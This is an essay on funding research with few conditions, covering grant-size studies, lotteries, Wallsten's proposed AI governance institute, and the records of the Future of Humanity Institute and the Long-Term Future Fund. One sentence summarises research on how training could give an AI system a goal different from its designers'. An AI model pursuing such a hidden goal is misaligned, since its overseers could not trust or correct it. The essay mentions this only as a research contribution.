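Howard Hughes and the Pioneer Award both give a lot of money to a few people. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, used data on Canadian researchers to test whether this is the best way to get outstanding papers. On average, the best paper from a researcher with twice the average grant would get 58% more citations than the best paper from one researcher with an average grant, but 14% fewer than the best paper from two researchers with average grants. Funding two people gives the better result because luck and talent vary so much.

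Two small grants also produced 20% more high-impact papers than one grant twice the size, because doubling a researcher's grant multiplied such papers by only about 1.67. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* found a similar pattern among life scientists in Japan by counting how often they worked on keywords that later became popular. Researchers with larger grants did this more often, but the funder got the most new topics for its money from the smallest grants, including those for people without outstanding records.

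Neither result comes from an experiment, and both leave out work that nobody can do cheaply. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples, and adds that a small group may never have enough people to learn from one another. It also notes that past performance predicts future performance fairly well, which is a reason to give more to the best researchers. But the biologist Bruce Alberts argued in 1985 that a laboratory becomes less productive when its grants exceed what its leader can manage, according to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*.

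*Improving disruptive research in the EU* (2026) compares papers on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, from Singapore and from a European programme. Each produced a similar number of papers, but Singapore had six with 200–315 citations and the European programme had one. Singapore still can't match the European Union's total, because its research system is too small. Major discoveries are so rare, even at the best institutions, that a country relying on a few such institutions will probably be disappointed. For the same reason, a single new institute modelled on RAND would probably disappoint too.

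### Lotteries and new trials

The evidence suggests that reviewers can't reliably pick the best projects, which gives funders more reason to give researchers freedom. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews much of this evidence. In one study of 6,873 heart and lung grants, reviewers' rankings barely helped to identify the grants that would lead to a top-10% paper. Given one grant that did and one that didn't, the rankings would have put them in the right order about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An Australian study estimated that 59% of 620 successful applicants would sometimes have missed out on funding with a different set of reviewers.

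These studies probably understate reviewers' abilities, because nobody can observe how projects that never got money would have turned out. Reviewers may be good at rejecting hopeless proposals but poor at ranking the rest. Poor ranking would not by itself justify funding people instead of projects, since a committee that chooses people might be just as unreliable.

Some funders therefore use a partial lottery, in which experts remove the weak applications and chance decides among the others. The British Academy does this for grants of up to £10,000. Times Higher Education reported that more candidates from ethnic minorities won awards in the first two rounds, but this doesn't show whether the research improved. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on research funding, has run simulations and trials of partial lotteries. In its report *A year in metascience (2025)*,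 it concluded that there was too little evidence to call them highly effective.

The unit had more success with a scheme in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Decisions came about three months sooner. Increasing the number of reviewers from three to nine also raised their agreement from 0.4 to 0.7, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But 66% of applicants surveyed doubted that the process would find suitable reviewers for them, according to Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age*.

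Another idea is the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of it. Wang tested whether one reviewer's enthusiasm predicts later citations, using 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer ranked about the same in citations as papers drawn at random, while those with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher.

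This is a warning against assuming that a lone supporter has seen something the others missed. But the test used finished papers, and reviewers gave up nothing by giving a high score. Someone with only one golden ticket might think harder before using it. Wang also describes research on ARPA-E, the American government's energy research agency, where programme directors can choose projects as ARPA's did in the 1960s. The directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and short-term results were not significantly worse.

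These trials compare ways of choosing proposals, so they provide little evidence about block funding for a whole institute. Governments are beginning to study that kind of funding too. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has invited proposals on how best to design and lead research institutions. The British unit has £49 million for 2026 to 2030, according to UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit*.

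### What citations miss

Admirers of the Howard Hughes study often exaggerate it. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, quotes an essay claiming that the institute's grants made scientists "96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work". That figure refers to the number of papers they published in the top 1% by citations. The prize winners in the comparison group published about eight such papers each during their careers, and the investigators 21. Most of these were surely good papers, but few scientists make even one discovery as important as Capecchi's.

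The Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes in American research funding, argues that MIRA may look ordinary for years because it is meant to produce rare discoveries. A short study of average citations would probably miss a few extraordinary results that came twenty years later. The objection is reasonable, but it also makes the case for giving researchers freedom hard to disprove, because a funder can always say that the great discovery is still to come.

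Citations would have been a particularly bad way to judge RAND. Much of its work was secret. Its study of bomber bases mattered because officials eventually acted on it, and Paul Baran's reports described a network that nobody built for years. Citations also favour crowded fields, where many people could cite a new paper. A researcher who opens a new subject may have almost no one to cite the work at first.

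### Young researchers in a new field

A Howard Hughes investigator in the 1990s was typically about to get tenure and had already published important work without a former supervisor. RAND's recruits were often younger and had much less of a record. A committee choosing such people has to rely more on interviews and references, and will probably make more mistakes.

The evidence on how young researchers respond to freedom is mixed. Myers and Tham found that longer grants encouraged risk-taking only among tenured professors. But *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes research on European Research Council grants which found that early-career winners were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky work, while grants had no such effect on senior scientists. Both results could be right, because an extra year on a hypothetical grant does little for someone who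 may soon need a new job, while a large grant can provide much of the security that a young scientist lacks.

*The geography of novel and atypical research* also describes a Japanese comparison of competitive project grants with block funding. Project grants were associated with more novel work among high-status scientists but less novel work among low-status ones. This is some of the most relevant evidence for an institute like RAND, which used block funding to hire people who were not yet well known. However, it is only a correlation, and the Japanese researchers' block funding came from inside established institutions.

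A new field such as AI safety research also lacks some of what made the Howard Hughes scheme work. The institute could call on distinguished scientists to criticize its investigators' work in detail, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that the quality of this advice might fall if the scheme grew much. In a small field, the few people able to give such advice may themselves be competing for the same money.

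Funders of young researchers could get better evidence by following the people they narrowly reject. STPI did this for the NIH's New Innovator Award, which supports early-career scientists, by comparing 115 winners with 120 unfunded finalists who had also scored well. Reviewers still preferred the winners, so the groups were not quite alike. If a funder instead chose winners by lottery from among its finalists, any later difference between winners and losers would be due to the award or to chance, not to the committee's skill in choosing people.

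## Who has proposed a RAND for AI, and what would it look like?

The most detailed plan comes from Scott Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. In March 2026 he proposed a small, independent institute to study AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and incentives under which people develop and use AI. Its scholars would choose their own questions and have enough money to pursue them for ten years or more.

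### Missing concepts

In the late 1940s, American officials had no settled way to think about nuclear weapons. Some wanted to hand nuclear materials to an international authority, while others wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Over about fifteen years, RAND's researchers and their associates developed more useful ideas, such as second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack) and crisis stability (which exists when neither side gains by attacking first). Wallsten believes these ideas made later arms control possible, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, though he admits nobody knows whether they would have appeared without RAND.

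He finds nothing comparable for AI. Even the phrase "AI safety" has at least four meanings: making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended, testing them for dangerous abilities, making products reliable, or designing institutions to govern AI. Delegates at an international summit may therefore all support AI safety but want quite different things.

Wallsten also thinks existing research has important gaps. Few studies test whether a company's safety promises change what it does. Methods for checking whether a country is keeping an agreement on AI are mostly still proposals. The standard model of a race to build advanced AI, which Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, is a game in which teams give up safety for speed. Such models use little data about real companies or governments.

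The institute's scholars might ask whether partial checks could support a partial agreement. Satellites can't observe the training of an AI model, but governments might track computer chips, electricity use and large cloud computing purchases. The scholars might also ask when competition makes AI safer and when regulation backfires. Wallsten doesn't assume that AI development needs governing, and he would consider it a success if the institute found that society should simply prepare for some risks.

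*The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, his follow-up article from the Technology Policy Institute, argues that governments can't wait for perfect theories because they are already making the decisions. American officials control chip exports, buy AI for the armed forces and approve data centres. Different officials do each of these things under different pressures, and they have no common way to judge whether their decisions work together.

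### What $12 million a year would buy

Wallsten's institute would employ ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers. It would appoint each senior scholar individually and have no programme directors to tell them what to study. Another 20 to 30 people would visit each year for three to six months, so a professor could take part without giving up a permanent job.

| Part of the budget | Yearly cost |
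|---|---|
| Pay for the 14 resident scholars | $3.0 million |
| Visiting scholars | $1.5 million |
| Computing and data | $0.3 million |
| Editing, workshops and contact with policymakers | $1.57 million |
| Leadership and administration | $2.45 million |
| Building, travel, benefits and reserve | $2.8 million |
| **Total** | **$11.62 million** |

Rounded up to $12 million, this is about $860,000 per resident scholar, although the residents' pay averages only about $214,000. The rest covers visitors and overheads, including some unusual expenses. Wallsten wants experienced editors to make the research itself readable, because he thinks communications staff usually remove the caveats that made it valuable. He also sets aside $800,000 for workshops, since deputy ministers and companies' chief scientists cost more to bring together than professors do.

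An endowment of $250 million would pay for all this if the institute drew 4.8% a year. Wallsten says the endowment would last forever, but that would require its investments to earn 4.8% a year above inflation. If they earned only 4% above inflation, the money would run out after about 46 years, which is still enough for research that he expects to take a decade or more.

He suggests that the companies developing the most advanced AI should provide the endowment. They could not take the money back, sit on the board or veto its decisions. Meta funded the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts in a similar way, putting $280 million that it cannot reclaim into a trust.

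Such a trust would stop donors from threatening to withdraw their money, but they could still choose sympathetic trustees at the start. Wallsten cites research that found founders have the most influence when they create an institution. If companies gave shares instead of cash, the institute would also have a financial interest in their success until it sold the shares.

The endowment may also never reach its full size. In his detailed budget, Wallsten assumes no income from it and suggests combining foundation gifts, government grants, membership fees and perhaps a smaller endowment. An endowment of $50 million would provide about $2.5 million a year, and the institute would have to raise more than $9 million annually. Donors would then regain much of the influence he wants to remove. The Santa Fe Institute, whose founders hoped for $300 million, still runs frequent deficits four decades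 later.

Wallsten would start with three or four scholars and $3–5 million in the first year, and reach full size in the fourth or fifth. If the research had not informed any policy, regulation or company decision after five years, he would redesign the institute or close it. This rule sensibly guards against a comfortable institute that achieves nothing, but five years is probably too short. The institute would only just have reached full size, and he thinks RAND's ideas took about fifteen years. Even the Howard Hughes investigators, who already had laboratories, pulled ahead of their peers only after four or five years.

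### Distance from governments and companies

Wallsten wants the institute to be far from Washington and Brussels so that its scholars can concentrate and avoid becoming part of the political world they study. He points out that RAND was in Santa Monica. But RAND's researchers still had close contact with the Air Force, which gave them problems to work on and an audience for their work.

The institute would also work without access to companies' private AI models or training data. Wallsten argues that scholars can study the incentives of AI companies and governments without examining a particular model, just as Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and deterrence, did not need enriched uranium to study nuclear strategy. Working without this access would save money and make the institute less dependent on companies' goodwill.

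The comparison is only partly right, because RAND's strategists had excellent access to secret information. Wallsten also wants the institute to report every year on whether companies' safety rules constrain them, and to investigate when governance fails. Outsiders can do some of this from public documents, but they can't easily tell whether a company delayed a product because of its safety rules or because the product wasn't ready. The institute wouldn't need access to the models, but it would probably need some access to companies' records and staff.

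In the same month, Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced the opposite kind of institute, one inside the company. The Anthropic Institute will use information that only the builders of advanced AI have, and the company promises to report candidly on what it learns, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026). The institute has about 30 people, drawn from three existing research groups, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Its staff can see much that Wallsten's scholars could not, but they may need to criticise their own employer's conduct.

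### A national laboratory and a "CERN for AI"

Calls for new strategic thinking about AI predate Wallsten's plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers compare AI with nuclear technology, traces one to Allen and Chan in 2017. They wanted a change in ideas like the one nuclear weapons had required.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre, the legal form under which RAND now works for the Air Force. The Department of Commerce would sponsor the centre, which would help with technical standards, export controls and the reliability of advanced AI. Its researchers could do technical work that Wallsten's scholars could not, but the department would assign them particular jobs, so they would not have the freedom RAND's researchers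 had in its early years.

In online discussions, some people interested in AI safety research have suggested funding technical work much more freely, for example by guaranteeing a long-term income to everyone who works on making AI systems behave as intended. One argument is that the American government once spent freely on mathematicians such as von Neumann. These are loose suggestions, and a funder would still have to separate serious researchers from people who mainly wanted the income.

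Many more proposals are modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member countries share accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and a "CERN for AI" would usually share computing power or facilities for testing AI. People use the name for very different plans. Kevin Kohler counted fourteen proposals in 2025, according to Wallsten, and RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the overlapping and competing proposals into five concepts.

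Wallsten describes the blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, as the most detailed. The proposed laboratory would have a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff. That is nearly €12 million per employee, so most of the money must be for something other than salaries, presumably computing equipment. Governments that contributed billions would expect a say in where the laboratory was and what it did. Wallsten's proposed institute would avoid disputes over this because it would need little equipment, but without that equipment it could not replace a laboratory whose researchers need to train large models.

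### Two superpowers and one obvious danger

RAND's two-player theories may be a poor guide to AI. Nuclear strategy in the 1950s had two main players, weapons that each side could roughly count, and an outcome that nearly everyone wanted to avoid. AI involves dozens of governments and thousands of companies, and its abilities are hard to observe. People can copy a model within hours, and the same model may help them design a medicine or a poison.

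Wallsten accepts these differences but replies that he wants to copy how RAND's researchers approached a new problem. He also says today's scholars have better tools for studying many players at once, including computer simulations. But better tools are useful only when researchers have a clear question. RAND's strategists wanted to make a catastrophic war less likely, and Wallsten concedes that AI governance has no equally clear aim.

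He also concedes that there may be no single problem to solve. The internet developed under technical standards, competition and piecemeal laws, without a general theory of how to govern it. He replies that the institute would cost little compared with the harm of needing such a theory in ten years and not having one. Running it for fifteen years at $12 million a year would cost $180 million. If better ideas could prevent $100 billion of harm, even a 0.18% chance of the institute supplying them would justify that cost.

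This calculation would justify almost any cheap project aimed at a large enough problem, so it can't show that a new institute is a better use of $180 million than more grants to existing researchers.

Other researchers think governments need better execution more than new theories. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed adapting methods from aviation and shipping. An international body would certify countries' rules and make access to markets depend on certification. Wallsten replies that nobody yet understands competition in AI well enough to know which old methods will work. He may be right, but governments could also learn by trying some of them.

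### Could existing bodies do the work?

Researchers were already creating a vocabulary before Wallsten's proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) introduces "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a situation in which major powers could sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects, for example with cyberattacks, so each would have less reason to try for a decisive lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stayed outside.

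These terms weaken Wallsten's claim that AI governance has nothing like RAND's vocabulary, but they don't refute it. Coining a term isn't enough, because RAND's ideas became useful when officials on both sides used them to make decisions. The new terms also come directly from the Cold War, and Wallsten has good reasons to doubt that Cold War ideas will fit AI governance.

RAND itself now does much of what Wallsten wants. Prasad and Schneider put its 2022 revenue at more than $350 million, which makes it about thirty times the size of his proposed institute. Its researchers study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. On the web page for its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND says it is trying to establish "analytic common ground" in debates about transformational AI, which is very close to the first task Wallsten sets his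 scholars.

Some of RAND's recent work also proposes new strategies. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' military AI. They draw on measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and recommend neither winning the race to AGI nor slowing it down. Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, compares seven basic strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. He finds that each depends on unsettled assumptions, and recommends keeping options open. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, try to turn polarised arguments into practical strategies.

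RAND's researchers can also start some of this work without a client. Chessen's project used RAND's own income and gifts from donors. RAND says these donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. RAND's page *Center on AI, Security, and Technology* describes much of the centre's research as independently initiated too. In 2023, RAND received a gift of $10.5 million that its president could spend at his discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

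Wallsten replies that RAND and university centres have other missions and depend on short grants. Even if donors can't change a report, they can refuse to fund the next one. A funder could remove that dependence by endowing a group inside RAND, which already has managers, buildings and contacts. Wallsten's budget allocates 45% to leadership, administration, facilities and related costs. An endowed group would have to obey RAND's management, and Frank Collbohm showed how far a president of RAND could interfere. It would still be a cheaper first experiment than a new institute.

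Part of the problem also lies inside the government, where a new institute could do little about it. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, finds that no American office is responsible for extending deterrence to threats against AI, such as the theft of a model or sabotage of the buildings that house it. Independent researchers could work out how serious different attacks are and what responses might deter them, but officials from several departments would still have to agree on a strategy.

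### Did Britain's institute decline?

Wallsten's best example of how fragile government institutes can be is the US AI Safety Institute, which had only $10 million. In June 2025 the government renamed it and changed its mission. The Commerce Secretary called its earlier work "censorship".

His British example is much weaker. He says the UK AI Safety Institute "suffered a similar fate" when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name suggests a narrower purpose, since security leaves out some subjects that people include in safety. But he gives no evidence that the institute lost money, staff or the ability to do good research.

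In his own March 2026 inventory, Wallsten lists the British institute's main work as testing advanced models before release. He credits it with testing at least 16 models, publishing free tools and showing that a government can build "serious technical capacity". This record is hard to reconcile with a decline like the American institute's. The British case shows that a government body can keep doing useful technical work even after ministers change its priorities.

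### One institute or several?

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that several bodies should govern different aspects of AI and coordinate with one another. The same argument can apply to research, since several institutes with different assumptions would be less likely to make the same mistake. For a similar reason, a funder with a hard problem should often support several approaches.

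Wallsten replies that even separate bodies need common ideas to cooperate. He would accept more institutes later but thinks there are too few good researchers to start several at once. Each small institute would also need its own director, building and accountants. He adds that nuclear strategy emerged mainly from one institution and spread from there.

That history is not quite right, because some of the important ideas began outside RAND. Wallsten credits the political scientist Bernard Brodie with an early account of deterrence and dates it to 1945, when Brodie was at Yale and RAND had barely begun. Schelling spent about a year at RAND, but his career was in universities. RAND did give such people information and colleagues.

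In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the founders of STABL, a new non-profit research organisation, say they will study how society can adapt to advanced AI. They think institutions change more slowly than AI improves, and that resilience is the most neglected way to manage the risks. They would probably ask different questions from RAND's strategists, who worry about conflict between states. A funder could learn a lot by supporting both and comparing the results.

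### Peers without a director

Wallsten worries that scholars left to themselves may study questions that are interesting but unimportant. He cites Diana Rhoten's 2004 study of six interdisciplinary university centres. Most of the centres had enough money and willing researchers but worked as loose collections of individuals. As remedies, he proposes a few guiding questions, a director with excellent judgement, and reviews by outsiders with no stake in the institute's survival.

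He nevertheless rejects managed research teams, partly because he believes Schelling, Wohlstetter, Brodie and Herman Kahn were "peers pursuing their own questions" when they worked on nuclear strategy. This description fits Schelling and perhaps Brodie, but it fits Wohlstetter badly because he led a team. A 1959 caption in Life magazine, which Prasad and Schneider reproduce, calls him "leader of RAND's general war studies". Kahn wasn't entirely free either, as his clash with Collbohm over civil defence shows.

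The difference matters because Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases, which did much to establish the importance of a second strike, took years of teamwork. Fourteen independent scholars might write a book as good as Schelling's, but they would find it harder to produce a study like Wohlstetter's. Wallsten could fix this fairly easily by letting a scholar with a promising question hire a temporary team.

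He would find it harder to replace the Air Force as a source of problems. At Wallsten's institute, one employee would follow upcoming government decisions and send the scholars' work to the right officials. Visitors and workshops would bring back some problems, but no organisation would regularly come with difficult questions it badly needed answered.

### Can anyone recreate RAND's conditions?

Prasad and Schneider think early RAND has lessons about talent, culture and intellectual freedom, but that the conditions behind its success "can't be replicated". They argue that its relative decline was partly inevitable, because the armed forces can no longer write "massive blank checks" to think tanks in order to beat the Soviet Union.

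Money is probably the easiest of those conditions to replace. RAND's 1948 budget of $3.5 million is roughly $45–50 million in today's prices. Wallsten wants about a quarter of that, for 26 permanent staff, and AI companies could easily afford it. An endowment might protect researchers better than the Air Force contract did, since no client could freeze it.

RAND's relationship with the Air Force would be much harder to recreate. The Air Force had asked for some of the advice it disliked, so it could not easily dismiss that advice as an outsider's opinion. Funders would have less power over an endowed institute, but officials and companies could ignore it. Prasad and Schneider are therefore probably right about RAND as a whole. Their argument is weaker against a small institute designed to have only some of RAND's advantages, provided its founders don't expect it to have RAND's influence.

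## What has come of funding AI safety researchers with few conditions?

Several funders have paid for AI safety research without deciding what each researcher should study. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave its staff a great deal of freedom for almost two decades. The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes charitable donations, made hundreds of small grants, many to individuals. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave RAND's president money to spend as he chose. Nobody seems to have compared the researchers in any of these schemes with similar researchers funded in another way, so the evidence is much weaker than that from biomedical research.

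### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 as a three-year project on humanity's long-term prospects. Sandberg (2024), who worked there, warns that his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is neither unbiased nor complete. James Martin, a wealthy writer on technology, provided the first money through a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford, which gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012.

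The institute's researchers had little freedom at first. Bostrom had only three paid researchers, and they had to take academic grants for work they thought less important. From 2006 to 2008, for example, the European Union paid them to study the ethics of improving human abilities. They wrote the reports it required and tried to keep some time for their own questions. A member later complained that chasing such grants had scattered the institute's work, and that donors might refuse to help as a result.

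In 2009 Bostrom started writing a book about existential risks, meaning threats that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The chapter on AI kept growing, and in 2014 he published it as *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller and the institute's best-known book. As with RAND's study of bomber bases, the researcher's freedom to change the question mattered a good deal, because a funder who had held Bostrom to his original outline would have got one chapter on AI. The institute also hired two technical AI safety researchers, in 2011 and 2012, when few universities took the subject seriously.

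Much more money came after the book. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the total that Martin's school, an insurance company and private donors had given before 2016. Sandberg describes the new money as generous and unrestricted. Researchers could set up their own groups, and the staff grew to about 40.

The institute was productive even when it was small. In less than two years from November 2005, its researchers produced 40 journal papers and five books, though Sandberg admits they did some of this work mainly to satisfy grants. Its later research included an estimate of how likely natural disasters are to cause human extinction and Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020). Its AI governance team became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

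This is a good record of influence for a group of that size. It is harder to tell how much of the group's work was right, because many of its conclusions concern events that are far off or may never happen. Sandberg also acknowledges that people outside the institute did much of the work of turning its topics into research fields.

The institute combined freedom with very little job security. It hired people for two or three years because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss permanent staff. Sandberg estimates that only about 30% of those hired were offered extensions, while the Howard Hughes Medical Institute kept more than 80% of its investigators at their first review. He thinks short contracts let the Oxford institute take chances on unusual people and attracted those who cared more about the work than about a career. But short contracts also give researchers a strong reason to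 avoid questions that may take five years to answer.

### Why did Oxford close it?

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from raising money or hiring. Many of its researchers left over the next three years. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quotes the closing statement, in which the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. For example, Sandberg says staff once had to read and write 308 emails before they could use a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. He also says the faculty's rules made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, although the institute needed computer scientists and biologists. The institute's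 AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape these restrictions.

Oxford has said little publicly about its reasons. It said that it regularly reviews how it organises research and acknowledged the institute's contribution, but did not explain the freeze. Some critics connect the closure with Bostrom, who apologised in January 2023 for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. Others point to the institute's ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement's reputation suffered in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency company of one of its largest donors collapsed. Either scandal may have made the faculty less willing to save the institute, but neither can explain the freeze, which began in 2020.

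Sandberg accepts part of the blame, writing that the institute neglected university politics, sent messages that other parts of Oxford misunderstood, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Most likely, the philosophy faculty could not comfortably run a fast-growing institute with its own biologists, computer scientists and donors, and both sides handled the problem badly. This explanation fits Wallsten's warning about university centres, though the faculty might describe the same events as ordinary oversight.

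The freeze also left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent. Open Philanthropy had let the institute choose its research but could not authorize it to hire. RAND avoided this problem in 1948 by leaving Douglas Aircraft and becoming its own employer.

### Two years to explore

The institute's Research Scholars Programme came closest to RAND's practice of hiring promising young people before choosing their problems. From 2018 it paid people early in their careers to spend two years on projects they chose themselves. They could do research, learn a subject, advise a government or write software.

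Applicants sent a list of questions they were curious about, some ideas for useful projects and short descriptions of two projects they might pursue. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, successful applicants did not have to carry out either project. The selection committee used the proposals to judge how people thought, then set a trial task and held interviews. It chose nine of about 150 applicants in the first round and ten of about 250 in the second. Just under half of those chosen were strangers to everyone on the committee when they applied.

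For *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, the programme's project manager collected comments from about 11 of the 19 scholars. One liked "the near-total freedom" best, and another called joining the best career decision available at the time. But several found the lack of structure difficult. One contrasted the programme with a master's thesis in mathematics, for which a supervisor had supplied the theorem and the scholar could check whether the proof worked. At Oxford, the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often couldn't tell whether a paper was good or whether progress was too slow.

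Each scholar met a personal adviser every two weeks, chose a board that reviewed their progress every three months, and could do a six-week project under a supervisor. But some lacked an expert in their own subject. One philosopher wanted more senior colleagues who could give specific guidance, as did a scholar in another field. A general adviser can help someone plan a career but may not notice a badly designed experiment.

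A little over half the scholars contributed these comments, and the project manager published them partly to help people decide whether to apply. Unhappy scholars may have been less likely to contribute. The complaints are therefore probably not exaggerated, but the comments can't show how common each experience was.

Some of the scholars did important work. Some helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which explains how training could produce an AI system with a different goal from the one its designers were training it to pursue. AI safety researchers have used its ideas since. Others contributed to a study in *Science* of how well measures against Covid-19 worked in 41 countries, and to a website that gave officials forecasts during the pandemic. The institute chose these examples as highlights, and the scholars did much of this work with other people.

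Ten scholars left in the autumn of 2020. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, one went to a technology policy centre in Washington, one became a postdoctoral researcher in AI ethics, and one stayed to help lead the institute's biotechnology team. These are good results, but the committee had turned down about 380 applicants in its first two rounds, and people who had beaten such strong competition might have found similar jobs anyway. Comparing the scholars with the best of the rejected applicants would have shown more about the value of two years of freedom than listing the scholars' successes.

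### Small grants to individuals

Many people who want to work on AI safety have no institute to join. Since about 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund has paid some of them directly. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists a $60,000 grant to a researcher for a year of independent work, to help him move from theoretical computer science into AI safety. The fund also supports conferences, courses and work on other long-term risks.

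A small committee chooses the recipients. In April 2019, according to *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), its members took open applications, voted independently and then tried to reach a consensus. Applicants had to describe what they would do, so the grants were formally for projects, but the committee also relied on what it knew about the person, and many projects were broad enough to leave the recipient plenty of choice.

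The fund grew quickly. Its managers, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, report that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. It accepted 37.4% of applications and usually replied within about a month. The fund was much quicker and less selective than the Oxford programme. That makes sense for small grants, since a long review could do the fund and its applicants more harm than a few bad choices would.

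In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked what had come of the fund's grants at least two years after it approved them. He searched the internet for each recipient and assessed whether the work had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. He assessed 23 grants and left out five others, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money | Share of money |
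|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

He summed this up as a success rate of 30–40%, but his own table suggests a higher rate. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and the rate would rise to 74% if all six unclear grants succeeded. The true rate is probably between the two, because Sempere later learned that some of the recipients he could find nothing about had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

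The sample is too small and mixed for a funder to learn much about AI safety research from it. Sempere published two of his judgements in full, and neither was about a grant for research. One was about a maker of videos on AI safety, who received $39,000 and whose average audience rose from about 20,000 views to 107,000. The other was about a community centre in Moscow, which used its $50,000 to stay open and later covered its own costs. Both achieved what the fund had hoped. Sempere also worked alone and quickly, without interviewing most of the recipients or asking experts to assess the research.

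A success rate would be a poor measure even if Sempere had judged every grant correctly, because it ignores how much each success was worth. If nine of ten equal grants fail and the tenth is worth 30 times its cost, the fund gets back three times what it spent, which is more than if all ten succeeded and each was worth twice its cost. One reader's first reaction to Sempere's results was that so many successes meant the fund was not taking enough risk, though the reader was unsure whether they would still think so after more thought.

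His most useful finding is that people who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. A fund could therefore wait until applicants have shown what they can do. This would save money on failures but favour people who can afford to work unpaid first. RAND reduced the same problem by paying for candidates to spend a week there.

Outsiders may find the fund's later grants even harder to judge. Of the recipients in 2022 and early 2023, 52 asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. Some may have had good reasons to ask, but an evaluator who relies on public information would miss their grants.

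A one-year grant also gives less freedom than it appears to. The recipient can choose the question but will soon need another grant or a job, and so has a reason to pick work that will look good within a few months. Economic theory on paying for risky work suggests that people explore more when they can fail early and still keep their funding. The fund could offer that by promising some recipients two or three years of support, but it could then help fewer people.

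### Gifts to RAND's president

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. He had previously run an American intelligence research agency and worked in the White House, and Open Philanthropy had been impressed by that work. Matheny started a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers needed on emerging technology and security.

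More gifts followed on the same terms. Matheny divided the $10.5 million of October 2023 between training, research, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China. Of Open Philanthropy's later gifts, he put $2.5 million into training and research in 2024 and then gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. A further $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024 brought the total to $29.5 million, a large sum for AI policy research but only about 8% of RAND's revenue in a single year.

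These gifts are person-based funding for RAND's president, Matheny. They let him start work that no client has ordered, much as Collbohm could with RAND's fees. But researchers who want money from Matheny's fund still have to persuade him or his managers that policymakers need the answer to their question. Researchers gain more freedom only if Matheny chooses to pass his own on to them. A donor who wanted to guarantee this would have to write it into the terms of the gift, for example by reserving half the money for projects that researchers choose.

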